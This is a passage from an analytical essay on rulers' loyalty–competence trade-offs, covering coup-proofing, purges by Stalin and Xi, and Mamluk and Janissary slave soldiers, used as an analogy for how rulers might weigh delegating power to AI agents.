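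McMahon and Slantchev also deny that rulers should choose incompetent generals. Competence, unlike resources, costs the ruler no money, so he does better to pick the ablest general from a group that profits from the regime, and then limit his resources. As evidence, they followed the 27 officers who served in Saddam Hussein's high command in 1987 and 1988, the last two years of the Iran–Iraq War. By 1990 or 1991, Saddam had kept 11 in the same position and promoted eight, while two had retired, two had died and four had disappeared from the record. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 76% of the officers, not counting the two who died.

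This is fairly weak evidence against the trade-off. The men had already survived years of screening for loyalty, and Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so he still needed good generals.

In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine argues that an army can also betray its ruler by standing aside while someone else overthrows him. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the old one. Romania's army behaved much as Paine would predict when it stopped using force against the crowds in December 1989. An uprising therefore may not keep an army loyal the way a foreign invasion would, because the soldiers can let the crowd win and keep their jobs.

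These theories differ on what rulers give up for loyalty. In Egorov and Sonin's model, rulers hire less able people, while in McMahon and Slantchev's, they hire able people but give them fewer resources. In both, the ruler may knowingly accept worse service.

### How rulers make a coup difficult

Quinlivan studied how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from coups. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. By his count, Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970 (McMahon and Slantchev give at least eight from 1950 onwards). Hafez al-Asad, who seized power in the last of them, was still president when Quinlivan wrote in 1999.

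A coup succeeds when a small group inside the state seizes a few critical points and everyone else quickly accepts the result. Rulers who coup-proof their regimes try to ensure that no small group has enough people to do this.

A ruler usually starts by filling the most sensitive posts with people whose fortunes depend on him. Saddam promoted men from his home town of Tikrit, and Asad relied on fellow Alawites, a religious minority. Such people are scarce. Saddam's own tribe was 0.1% of Iraq's population. Alawites made up 12% of Syria's, and Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, they would have supplied fewer than 14 men per 1,000 Syrians. Securing Northern Ireland at its worst took about 20 per 1,000. A ruler who needs a large army therefore has to arm people he does not fully trust.

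A second armed force can keep that army in check. It must be able to fight disloyal troops near the capital, though not to win a civil war, so it needs heavy weapons and a chain of command that bypasses the defence ministry. Officers planning a coup then have to bring in more units, and each extra conspirator makes discovery more likely. Quinlivan argues that good technical training helps the ruler, because a well-trained officer understands how much force he would need to beat the ruler's guards. The detailed planning he considers necessary gives the security services more to find.

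The guards can become a threat themselves. In 1984, when Asad was recovering from a serious illness, his brother Rifaat commanded the largest force in Damascus and seemed ready to succeed him. Asad moved loyal units into the city, and the two sides faced each other for weeks before Rifaat backed down. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam formed a Special Republican Guard, partly to protect the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

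A security service can also betray the ruler, so it needs rivals. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, then Iraq's only security chief, nearly succeeded in a coup. The regime afterwards created several agencies to watch the army and each other. Rulers may also rotate officers before they build a following, or staff units with men from other regions. A newly arrived officer has few friends to conspire with, but he also barely knows his troops.

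Rulers reward loyalty with privileges as well as salaries. Saudi Arabia used oil money to subsidise the tribes that supplied its National Guard. Syria had less money, so Asad's regime rewarded its supporters with import licences and let security officials profit from smuggling through Lebanon. To Quinlivan, the occasional reform campaigns seemed meant to limit this corruption rather than end it. Such arrangements make agency loss harder to estimate, because some of what looks like theft from the ruler is part of how he compensates officials.

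Shared guilt can keep agents loyal even more effectively than money. Iraq's secret police had committed so many of the regime's crimes that they could not expect to survive its fall. Kurdish rebels once captured a prison defended by 300 secret policemen and guards, and a journalist reported that none of the defenders survived.

### Does coup-proofing work?

Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived, so his cases cannot show how often the same methods failed elsewhere. To correct this, the political scientist Erica De Bruin looked at failures as well as successes. Her dataset, which she describes in *6+1 Questions* (2021), covers the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years.

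A ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Coup-proofing can lower the chance of success while provoking more attempts. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, studied counterbalancing, the use of presidential guards, militarised police and other forces outside the army's command to check the army. She found that counterbalancing made attempts less likely to succeed but was not associated with fewer attempts, and that creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

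De Bruin also studied 16 coup attempts closely; 12 failed and four succeeded. Rival forces made it harder for plotters to coordinate, but it mattered more that some soldiers fought back. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of her 2020 book, she argues that guards resist because they expect the new government to demote or disband them.

The review adds that the risk of a coup attempt in the first year depends on the type of force. New popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. De Bruin also concedes that she cannot rule out reverse causation, in which rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup.

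Whether counterbalancing benefits the ruler depends on how much it lowers the success rate of coups and how much it raises the number of attempts. If it cut the success rate from 50% to 30%, for example, attempts could rise by two thirds before the ruler was worse off. An increase that lasts only a year or so would probably be worth it to a ruler who hopes to stay in power for decades. De Bruin is more pessimistic, partly because a coup attempt is more likely to turn into a civil war when an armed rival force exists.

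Other evidence is mixed. Powell (2017) reviews several studies that found coup-proofing can make coups less likely. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that sophisticated coup-proofing gives rulers more time but leaves the general risk of a coup high. In the same region, Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that counterbalancing and military spending work better against senior officers, while social spending does more to keep junior officers loyal.

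Rulers can sometimes protect themselves without giving up as much. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, argue that regimes founded by rebels last unusually long because the leader and his commanders learned to trust each other during the war, which makes their promises to share power believable. A ruler who inherits an army has no such history with its officers.

### The cost on the battlefield

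The 1973 Arab–Israeli War shows what coup-proofing can do to an army. Egypt and Syria had each just received several hundred modern T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal. Syria gave them to the Republican Guards and two armoured divisions held in reserve. Syria's attack had surprise and a carefully prepared plan, but the divisions leading it had older tanks. The Republican Guards entered the battle on the third day, attacking with two battalions in a fight between whole divisions, and seem to have lost many of their new tanks.

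Separate chains of command can also leave senior commanders uninformed. Iraq's chief of staff in 1990 later said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge. The Saudi air force often restricted fuel on training flights, which kept pilots from flying far but presumably left them with less practice.

In a statistical study of interstate wars between 1965 and 1999, Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) also found that armies fought less effectively the more their rulers had coup-proofed them. Caitlin Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army* (2015) connects differences in battlefield performance to how rulers promote, train and command their officers. De Bruin credits Talmadge and others with showing that coup-proofing can weaken armies in battle.

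Coup-proofing can also weaken a ruler against rebels. Powell argues that it does the most harm when a ruler is afraid to send the guards away from the capital, because the best troops then stay there while a rebellion grows in the provinces.

Rulers do relax their protections against betrayal when military weakness threatens their own survival. Iraq began its war with Iran in 1980 with loyal but often incompetent commanders and a Republican Guard of about one brigade. Saddam replaced many of the commanders. After a meeting in March 1987 about the danger of defeat, he expanded the Guard to 28 brigades, recruiting well beyond Tikrit and drafting college students. He still kept Guard units near Baghdad. After a foreign coalition badly defeated his army in Kuwait in 1991, much of southern Iraq rose against him, but the capital stayed quiet and the forces that protected him kept him in power.

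### What an average score would miss

It makes sense for rulers to accept so much bad service if losing power is bad enough. Suppose controlling the state is worth 100 a year to a ruler. An able commander's routine failures reduce that value by 5 a year, and he has a 2% yearly chance of overthrowing the ruler. A mediocre commander's failures reduce it by 10 a year, but his chance is only 1%. The mediocre commander is the better choice if the ruler would lose more than 500, the value of five years of rule, by being overthrown. A ruler who hopes to govern for decades, or who expects his successors to kill him, would put the loss far higher.

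An average reliability score would rank these two commanders in the opposite order. The able one carries out more of his orders, and joining a coup would count as one failure among hundreds, the same as a late report. A score for AI agents would have the same problem. A ruler would need to know the rate of routine failure and the chance of defection separately. The chance of defection is much harder to measure because a commander may have only one real opportunity to defect in his career.

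## What do purges show about the risks rulers accept?

A ruler can rarely measure how likely a commander is to defect, so he may get rid of commanders he distrusts before they can. In a purge, he dismisses, arrests or kills a group of officers or officials he distrusts. *Purging Militaries* counts 1,007 military purges under 566 leaders in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005, an average of nearly two per leader.

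A harsh purge is not always a sign that a ruler has a strict standard for reliability. Its timing and size also depend on whether he can get away with it, how well he can tell friends from enemies, and whether he wants to frighten those who stay. A ruler who wrecks his own high command on a suspicion may therefore be more willing to trust an AI agent of uncertain obedience than the purge suggests.

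### When can a ruler afford a purge?

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) argues that rulers purge when a coup would probably fail, rather than when one is most likely. Officers can usually see a purge happening, and a strong army will stage a coup before the purge weakens it. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Within 17 hours the army had taken the key state buildings and arrested Sharif.

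Sudduth's model has two periods. The officers have a chance *p*₁ of winning a coup now, and would have a chance *p*₂ later if the ruler left them alone. A purge takes time to work, because dismissed officers keep their supporters for a while and their successors have yet to take control. A purge of intensity *c* therefore leaves today's chance unchanged but cuts the later one to *p*₂/(1 + *c*). The officers put up with it if

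*p*₂/(1 + *c*) ≥ *p*₁

Suppose the officers have a 10% chance of overthrowing the ruler now, because they are in disarray, but expect a 40% chance once they have regrouped. The ruler can purge them until the later chance also falls to 10% without giving them a reason to strike first. If their chance is already 40% and would stay there, even a small purge gives them a reason to act at once, so the ruler leaves them alone.

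To test this, Sudduth used news reports to identify purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003, counting only removals that appeared politically motivated. Leaders purged their militaries in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or 10%. Compared with other leaders, those who had taken power in a coup faced a lower risk of another coup for about their first three years and were more likely to purge for about their first six. Sudduth's explanation is that a successful coup has just shown everyone how many armed men support the new ruler. Leaders who had come to power in other ways purged least at the start, when their risk of a coup was highest.

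Purges were also more likely, and reached higher ranks, when the risk of a coup was below the country's usual level. This result is less direct because Sudduth had to estimate the risk with another statistical model. The theory also covers only leaders who remove rivals gradually, not mass killings by dictators who already dominate their armies.

If Sudduth is right, a ruler may keep a general he deeply distrusts because dismissing him would be more dangerous, then purge him years later without having become any more suspicious. Sudduth (2026), in *Double-Edged Swords*, reports that a military purge within the previous three years reduces the likelihood of a successful attempt to remove the leader by nearly 13%. Some of that apparent benefit may come from rulers choosing safe moments to purge.

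### Why would a ruler knowingly remove innocent people?

In *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (2006), Gregory, Schröder and Sonin model a dictator who loses power if his enemies exceed a certain share of the population. He knows how many enemies there are but not who they are. His secret police miss some of them and accuse some loyal people.

Let *a* be the share of enemies in the population, *L* the largest share the dictator can survive, and *q* the share of real enemies among the accused. To get back down to the limit, he has to remove a share of the population equal to

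*m* = (*a* − *L*)/(*q* − *L*)

Poor police work lowers *q*, which raises *m*. For example, suppose a population of 1,000 includes 100 enemies, and the dictator is safe if enemies are no more than 8% of those who remain after the purge. If the police judge people correctly 70% of the time, they accuse 70 of the 100 enemies but also 270 of the 900 others. Only about a fifth of the accused are real enemies, so the dictator has to remove many people to catch enough of them.

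| How often the police judge people correctly | People removed | Innocent people among them |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 22 | 0 |
| 90% of the time | 48 | 24 |
| 70% of the time | 159 | 126 |

In the last row, the dictator removes more people than there are enemies in the whole population. He and the dictator in the first row both want enemies to be no more than 8% of the population, and the difference in how many people they remove is entirely due to the police.

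Stalin seems to have reasoned much this way. Gregory and colleagues cite a remark that purging the party would achieve its goal "even if only 5 percent of those killed are truly enemies". In July 1937 the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, set an initial limit of about 76,000 executions for its "mass operations" against supposed enemies among the population. With Stalin's encouragement, it eventually executed nearly 387,000 people.

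The model fits Stalin's record less well in another respect. It predicts that a more secure dictator removes fewer people, but Stalin killed many more in 1937 than in 1930, even though Gregory and colleagues themselves say his control of the party and police was far firmer in 1937. They argue that by then he saw more enemies, had more trouble identifying them and feared a war. That may be true, but such reasons are easy to find afterwards, and Gregory and colleagues acknowledge that three campaigns in one country can show only whether the facts are consistent with the model.

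In Sudduth's model, rulers purge more when they are secure, whereas in Gregory and colleagues' model they purge less. Both can be right because the first concerns generals and the second concerns ordinary citizens. Generals can strike first when a purge begins, so a ruler has to be fairly secure before he dares to remove them. Ordinary citizens cannot easily do that, so a secure dictator simply has less need to remove them.

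### Purges as discipline for those who stay

A purge can also benefit a ruler when the available replacements are no better, on average, than his existing officials. *Mass Purges* (Montagnes and Wolton 2019) models a ruler with many subordinates. Some share his aims, while the rest want only the privileges of office. He cannot see which are which or how hard anyone works, but he can see whether each one meets a target. Those who share his aims try harder and so miss it less often.

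Suppose that 100 of a ruler's 300 officials share his aims and the other 200 are opportunists. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second meet the target, 20 officials who share his aims and 100 opportunists fail. The ruler dismisses all 120 and recruits replacements from the same population, in which one person in three shares his aims. He loses 20 officials who share his aims and gains 40, so their number rises from 100 to 120, even though the purge missed the 100 opportunists who met the target.

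In the model, harsher punishment always makes officials work harder, but it improves the selection of officials only while the punishment is fairly mild. When punishment is severe, fear drives more opportunists to meet their targets, so the ruler can infer less from success about who shares his aims.

Soviet and Chinese party purges show that more violent purges do not necessarily expel more people. The Soviet party expelled between 5% and 22% of its members in the 1930s purges listed by Montagnes and Wolton. The Chinese party, whose purges were generally much less violent, expelled between 9% and 23% in its campaigns between 1947 and 1958.

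The model covers rank-and-file officials, so it fits the hundreds of thousands whom China's discipline bodies punish each year better than it fits a purge of generals. It also assumes that the ruler learns from results. *Can Mass Purges Root out Corruption?*, by Wolton, Wang and Lützenrath, uses a related model of anti-corruption campaigns and finds that a mass purge always increases the proportion of corrupt agents if detection is so good that nobody steals during the campaign. *The accountability dilemma in mass purges* (2026) adds that such campaigns have often led to inefficiency and economic decline, as in China and Vietnam.

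### Stalin's purge of the Red Army

In May 1937 the NKVD arrested Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the deputy defence commissar, and several other senior officers, accusing them of leading a fascist-backed "military conspiracy". Tukhachevsky confessed under torture to being a German agent. On 11 June a closed court sentenced him and seven other commanders to death, and the state executed them the next day.

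The purge then spread through the officer corps. The defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, called on servicemen to denounce hidden enemies, and many did so eagerly. According to HistoryNet, 2,238 officers were under arrest and 15,426 had lost their posts by the end of December. Whitewood (2012) estimates in *The Red Army and the Terror* that the purge affected at least 35,000 army leaders.

Zakharov and Sonin (2025), in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, collected biographies of the 1,844 officers who held general-grade ranks when the purge began. The state executed at least 780 of them. The table adds those who died in custody before sentencing or went to prison camps. (The abstract gives higher proportions than these counts support.)

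| Rank | Officers | Killed or imprisoned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals and army commanders | 40 | 34 | 85% |
| Corps commanders | 113 | 97 | 86% |
| Division commanders | 455 | 274 | 60% |
| Brigade commanders | 1,236 | 566 | 46% |

Historians disagree about whether Stalin believed in the conspiracy. Some think he was removing potential rivals, while others think German intelligence may have deceived him with forged evidence. Zakharov and Sonin compare the purges a ruler would carry out in each case. A ruler who knows of one plotter should arrest the people around him, since they are the most likely to have joined the plot. A ruler who has no information about plotters should spread the arrests evenly to break up the connections any future plotters would need. In their example of twelve generals in a ring, the uninformed ruler removes every third one.

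The arrests look more like the second pattern. Officers who had served under Tukhachevsky or his co-defendants were at slightly higher risk in the second quarter of 1937, when the case was under way, but not afterwards. Zakharov and Sonin conclude that the purge was preventive. The evidence counts against the idea that Stalin was reacting to a specific, known group of plotters. It doesn't rule out that he believed in a huge conspiracy whose members he could not identify, because that belief would also have led him to spread the arrests widely.

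An officer's risk depended heavily on broad categories such as ethnicity and past service. With other characteristics held constant, the chance of execution or imprisonment was about 90% for ethnic Latvians and 53% for ethnic Russians. Official visits to Germany raised an officer's risk by about 13 percentage points. The risk was about 12 points lower for veterans of the First Cavalry Army, which had close ties to Stalin. The NKVD was evidently guessing at loyalty from an officer's background, much as Gregory and colleagues would expect of a police force with poor information.

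#### What did it cost the army?

Zakharov and Sonin also argue that Stalin targeted the most competent officers. At the same rank, a 40-year-old had a 66% chance of being executed or imprisoned, compared with 38% for a 60-year-old. If the army promoted people on merit, the younger of two officers at the same rank was probably the abler one, because he had risen faster. The loyalty–competence trade-off would explain why abler officers were in more danger.

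But youth is an imperfect measure of competence. Zakharov and Sonin cite research showing that young men are more likely to rebel, and Stalin may have feared the younger officers for that reason. Other possible signs of ability give mixed results. Officers who had held senior rank in the old imperial army were at higher risk in some analyses, but that background was also politically suspect. A medal for service before 1926 made no clear difference to an officer's risk.

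Germany invaded in June 1941, and the Red Army lost enormous numbers of men and vast territory in the first year. Many historians partly blame the purge. Zakharov and Sonin found that in 1941 and 1942 the army was more likely to promote younger officers, the kind it had lost in 1937 and 1938. They call this the first systematic evidence that the purge damaged the army's capacity, though they admit it is correlational. The finding suggests that the army needed the officers it had lost, but it cannot show how many battles they would have won or how much of the disaster was due to surprise and other causes.

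Sudduth argues that rulers who expect a war are unlikely to remove experienced commanders just beforehand. But Stalin did so as a world war approached. He either underestimated how much the purge would weaken the military or thought that disloyal generals would be even more dangerous in a war. Either way, he accepted a large risk from abroad to reduce one at home.

### Xi's purge of the People's Liberation Army

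Xi Jinping has removed senior officers of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) since he came to power in 2012, but the campaign that began around 2023 is far larger. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) presents a database from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute. It lists 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since 2022 and another 65 who were missing or potentially purged, for a total of 101 by February 2026.

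The campaign hit the highest rank hardest. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or reached that rank afterwards, 41 (87%) were purged or potentially purged. Xi himself promoted 35 officers to full general from 2020 onwards, and 29 of them (83%) were purged or potentially purged. All but three of the 35 seem to have come under investigation. One of the three died of illness, and Xi promoted the other two only in December 2025.

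These figures depend on how we count missing officers. Lin and colleagues count an officer as potentially purged if he misses important meetings. For example, 14 generals and five lieutenant generals missed the party's plenum in October 2025. Some may have been ill, and investigators may have cleared others. Wang Qiang, who led the Central Theater Command, disappeared and came back before someone else replaced him. The defence minister, Dong Jun, also seems to have survived an investigation. But investigations of senior officers often take months, and sometimes up to a year, so more of the missing officers may still be confirmed as purged.

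On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. That left only one of the six generals appointed in 2022 to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He had spent his career on discipline and personnel rather than operations.

The authorities usually cite corruption. Corruption does explain part of the campaign, particularly in the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles and has had corrupt procurement since 2015. All four of its past commanders have been purged. But in CSIS's essay collection *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, Thomas Christensen calls the corruption charge against Zhang a "red herring", because anyone near the top of the PLA has taken bribes, paid them or tolerated them. The PLA's newspaper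 also said Zhang and Liu had "seriously trampled on and undermined" Xi's authority. If Christensen is right, corruption does not explain why Xi removed these particular men when he did.

Xi removed officers without a visible backlash, which fits Sudduth's theory that rulers purge when officers are too weak to resist. But this does not independently test the theory, because nobody outside the leadership knows how likely a coup was before the purge.

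#### What has it cost the PLA so far?

The PLA had its most visible difficulties around Taiwan. In 2024 it launched two large exercises, each within three or four days of a Taiwanese action that Beijing disliked. In April 2025 it took 19 days to respond, then held a smaller "drill" and did not announce its name until the second day. The Eastern Theater Command, which is responsible for Taiwan, had lost its commander in March and did not get a new one until December.

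Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 in 2024 to six in 2025. Four of the 2024 exercises involved more than one branch of the armed forces, but none did in 2025. Lin and colleagues suspect this was because the purge had reached the Joint Staff Department, which plans such exercises.

The evidence of damage is still thin. Political caution could also have delayed the Taiwan exercises, and the number of joint exercises varies from year to year. Overall Chinese military activity around Taiwan, Japan and the South China Sea increased in 2025. A week after the Eastern Theater Command got a new commander, it held a larger and better-organised exercise. The purge seems to have made complicated operations harder but left routine ones largely intact. Nobody has seen how the acting commanders would handle a war.

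Replacing the missing officers will be slow. Taylor Fravel calculates in the CSIS collection that the campaign has affected about 52% of some 176 senior posts. Top commanders usually come from one grade below, but 56 officers in that grade have gone too, and an officer normally spends three to five years in a grade before promotion.

Xi's purges may have reduced the risk of defection but encouraged false reporting. Joel Wuthnow expects the successors to be better educated than the old guard, and thinks Xi may trust them more after careful vetting. Christensen worries that they will tell Xi only good news, particularly if their predecessors were purged for expressing honest doubts about the PLA's readiness for war.

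### Do purges show intolerance or tolerance?

A supporter of the restraint argument can find ample evidence in purges. Stalin and Xi risked military strength to remove people they merely suspected, including some they had promoted themselves. On this view, rulers who treat a loyal-looking general this way will surely refuse to depend on an AI agent that might be misaligned.

But Stalin and Xi kept appointing people. If Xi had been unwilling to accept generals he could not fully trust, the fate of the 35 he promoted would have been a good reason to stop promoting anyone. By February 2026 he had permanent appointees in 11 of the 52 key posts that Lin and colleagues examined, and acting ones in another 23. Twelve seemed to be vacant, and there was no information about the other six. The new appointees came from the same institution, had served under the same commanders and had been exposed to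 the same corruption. Stalin even took back some of the officers he had arrested. The NKVD released at least 117 of the senior officers without a conviction, and at least 95 of them returned to service, often in their old jobs, and fought in the war.

An earlier Chinese purge is an even clearer example, because it left the army in the hands of people associated with the most serious disobedience the party had faced in years. Senior commanders had at first opposed using the army against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Over the next three years, the leadership replaced six of the seven regional commanders as rival factions fought for control of the army. According to John Culver, also writing for CSIS, the officers who emerged at the top were largely affiliated with the factions that had opposed the intervention.

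So rulers can be harsh with individual officers while still depending on officers as a group. How harsh they are also seems to vary with the post. Stalin killed or imprisoned 46% of Soviet brigade commanders and about 86% of officers at the level of corps commander and above. A month after the fall of Zhang and Liu, Xi had left most of the Central Military Commission empty but had found at least acting commanders for most of the services. This is what we would expect if rulers worry most about the people best placed to overthrow them. Xi may also find it easier to do without commission members than without service commanders.

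The second reading also has a weakness. Xi promoted another two generals in December 2025, although by then he had lost most of those he had promoted since 2020. Each new appointee may look trustworthy to the ruler at first, but Xi must have known by then that his first impressions were poor. His use of acting commanders may be a compromise that keeps a post filled while making the holder easier to remove.

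### Choosing people when there is nobody else

A ruler who appoints a general he doubts shows that he prefers that general to an empty post, or to the other candidates. We can't tell from this whether he would prefer a machine to the general, because no machine could do the job. For the same reason, we can't infer from the number of officers Stalin killed or appointed what he would have done with an AI that could command a corps.

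The purges confirm that rulers will give power to people whose loyalty nobody can guarantee. But a ruler who accepts very unreliable officers because an army is useless without them could still refuse a somewhat more reliable AI agent, either because he already has people to do the work or because the AI could fail everywhere at once.

In Montagnes and Wolton's model of purges, when replacements are only as good as the current officials, the ruler dismisses only those who fail. When replacements are much better, and he loses little by using purges and violence, he also dismisses some who have succeeded. By analogy, a ruler who came to believe that AI agents were more reliable than officials might replace people who had done nothing wrong. The analogy is loose, because the model assumes that the ruler knows how good the replacements are on average and that each of them succeeds or fails independently.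 Neither assumption is safe for many copies of a new AI model.

In Sudduth's model, officers put up with a purge because they expect the army to recover its strength later. If they thought machines were about to replace them for good, they would have no recovery to wait for, and even a small chance of a successful coup might be worth taking. A ruler could therefore keep his officers long after he had come to prefer AI, because he feared a coup if he tried to replace them.

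## What happened when rulers could choose a different kind of agent?

For about a thousand years, Muslim rulers could buy foreign boys and raise them as soldiers instead of relying on local warriors. In the twentieth century, the Soviet leadership could hand some of its work to machines. These rulers chose between two kinds of agent, so their choices are better evidence of how a ruler might compare officials with AI than the purges by Stalin and Xi, who could only replace officers with other officers.

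### Why rulers bought their soldiers

A mamluk (Arabic for "one owned") was a slave trained as a soldier. As Petry explains in *The Mamluk Sultanate*, the Abbasid caliphs made such slaves a prominent part of their army in the ninth century. Earlier caliphs had depended on Bedouin Arab tribes, but the tribes' descendants had largely blended into the local population. Imported slaves owed their status to whoever had bought them, so the caliphs expected them to be loyal.

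In *The Strategic Rationale for Military Slavery*, Pipes compares slave soldiers with the other outsiders a ruler could recruit, mercenaries and allied tribes. Mercenaries and tribesmen came in groups with their own leaders, and could desert or attack the ruler if the plunder disappointed them. The ruler could choose slaves individually. They were usually children, far from home and cut off from local society, and they spent years learning the ruler's religion, language and way of fighting. They had no farms or herds to return to, and the ruler could forbid them to marry.

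Rulers also paid for loyalty. Petry quotes the historian Ibn Khaldun, who became a judge in Cairo in the 1380s and wrote that masters doubled the soldiers' pay and enlarged their land grants after their training. Some of the loyalty was real. History Today's *Masters and Mamluks* quotes an account of a commander who saw his side routed and told his freed slaves they could leave. They answered that it would be unjust to abandon the man who had freed them.

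The system was slow and expensive. A ruler had to buy soldiers years before he could use them, and a declining dynasty had to buy the kind of slaves it had once captured. Slave soldiers also often failed to remain subordinate. Their isolation led many to see themselves as a privileged caste that deserved a large share of the state's money, and Petry writes that few regimes managed to confine them to military work. Some rulers became figureheads for their own slaves. Pipes counts about fifty rulers who had started out as military slaves.

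Yet he also finds slave soldiers in nearly every Muslim dynasty between the ninth and nineteenth centuries. Many historians think rulers wanted agents to use against rivals at home, whereas Pipes thinks rulers mainly needed soldiers because their own subjects would not fight for them. In either case, rulers kept buying slaves despite a long record of revolts, because they thought the alternatives were worse.

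### Egypt in 1250

Al-Salih Ayyub, the sultan of Egypt, had a divided army, and branches of his dynasty, the Ayyubids, were quarrelling over Syria. In the 1240s he imported more than 1,000 Turkish slave soldiers from the steppes as a bodyguard, housed them in a garrison on the Nile and named the regiment after himself. By then, rulers had been using slave soldiers for about four centuries.

Louis IX of France invaded Egypt in 1249, and al-Salih died during the campaign. El-Merheb (2023), in *Louis IX and the transition from Ayyubid to Mamluk sultanate*, contrasts Egypt's hereditary military elite, which failed to drive the French out, with the new Mamluk soldiers, who defeated them. The Egyptians captured Louis and held him for ransom.

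Al-Salih's son, Turan Shah, then arrived to take the throne and made clear that he would replace the Mamluk officers with his own men. The officers killed him on 2 May 1250. In the second part of his study, El-Merheb argues that Louis's captivity created the right circumstances for the killing. As in McMahon and Slantchev's model, the coup came once the outside threat had shrunk.

The soldiers seem to have been loyal to al-Salih, who had bought and trained them, but that loyalty did not pass to his heir. Relying on the old elite would not have been safe either. Al-Salih's vizier and army commander, Fakhr al-Din, belonged to that elite, and he also tried to seize power when the sultan died, though with less success than the Mamluks.

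The Mamluks ruled Egypt for another 267 years, and their own sultans had the same trouble. In 1260 the sultan Qutuz defeated a Mongol army in Palestine. He then refused to make an officer named Baybars governor of Aleppo, and Baybars and several other officers killed him on the way home. The officers swore loyalty to Baybars only after he had recognised their privileges. About 47 sultans reigned over the whole period, for an average of less than six years each.

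The system had safeguards. A Mamluk's sons were born free, so in principle they could not follow him into the elite. The political scientist Blaydes writes that the Mamluks collectively controlled most of Egypt's arable land and gave individuals only temporary grants, which the state could revoke. These rules made it hard for one officer to build a hereditary power base but did nothing to stop a group of officers from acting together against the sultan.

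### Did slave soldiers shorten reigns?

In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Blaydes and Chaney (2013) compared how long monarchs ruled in Western Europe and the Islamic world before 1500. Reigns were similar in length in the eighth century, but Christian kings later ruled longer than Muslim sultans. European kings raised armies through feudal lords, who held their own land and could therefore bargain with the king. Sultans who bought their soldiers had less need to bargain with local notables. Blaydes and Chaney argue that these limits on kings made European politics more stable.

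The paper's online appendix also analyzes whether rulers were deposed, using data on 1,574 rulers. The table shows how much more or less likely Western European rulers were to be deposed than Muslim rulers.

| Century | Difference in the chance of being deposed |
|---|---|
| 8th | 14 percentage points more likely |
| 9th | 10 points more likely |
| 10th | 27 points less likely |
| 11th | 14 points less likely |
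| 12th | 21 points less likely |
| 13th | 18 points less likely |
| 14th | 21 points less likely |
| 15th | 35 points less likely |

The appendix uses a small model to explain why a ruler might choose slave soldiers anyway. Soldiers hold a fraction *γ* of the land, which they lose if they revolt and fail. A revolt succeeds with probability *π*. They revolt if

*π* > *γ*

Suppose a revolt has a 20% chance of success. Lords who hold 40% of the land stay loyal because they have too much to lose, and the ruler keeps the other 60% for certain. Slave soldiers who own nothing will revolt, which gives the ruler a 20% chance of losing everything and an 80% chance of keeping everything. He keeps 80% on average with the soldiers, so he does better with them even though they are more likely to overthrow him.

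That result depends on the model's assumption that the ruler cares only about the present. If he faces the same risk in every period, he has a 59% chance of losing the throne within four periods, and over that time the lords are already a slightly better choice. A ruler who hopes to reign for decades should therefore be more cautious than the model implies. But the model also overstates the danger of slave soldiers, since real ones had pay and land grants to lose and did not revolt at every opportunity.

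The historical comparison is suggestive at best. The data count a ruler as deposed if a foreign conqueror removed him, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with disloyal soldiers. The table also shows only the difference between the regions, so the gap could have opened because European kings became safer, the change Blaydes and Chaney emphasise, without sultans becoming any less safe. The two regions also differed in many other ways. According to the appendix, reigns in Japan began to lengthen around 1142, roughly when feudal institutions emerged. This supports the argument about feudalism but provides little evidence about slave soldiers.

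A ruler who replaced officials with AI might face a similar trade-off. He would no longer have to share the state's wealth with a human elite, but he would give up the protection of an elite with something to lose.

### Janissaries and foreign guards

The Ottoman sultans introduced slave soldiers in the fourteenth century, according to the Middle East Forum's *Military Slaves*. The best known were the Janissaries, an infantry corps that the sultans filled by taking boys from Christian families, mostly in the Balkans, and raising them as Muslims. For a long time the Janissaries were among the best infantry in Europe.

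Early Janissaries were not supposed to marry while they served. As the sultans relaxed this rule, soldiers started families, enrolled their sons in the corps and took up trades in Constantinople. These ties to the rest of society gave the Janissaries interests of their own, whereas the Mamluks had developed theirs because of their isolation.

In 1622 the young sultan Osman II, who blamed the Janissaries for a failed campaign against Poland, was rumoured to be planning a new army to replace them. The Janissaries deposed and killed him. The dynasty did not get rid of the corps until 1826, when Mahmud II formed new infantry units, the Janissaries mutinied, and his artillery shelled their barracks. Unlike Osman, Mahmud had a rival force ready to fight for him before he moved against the Janissaries.

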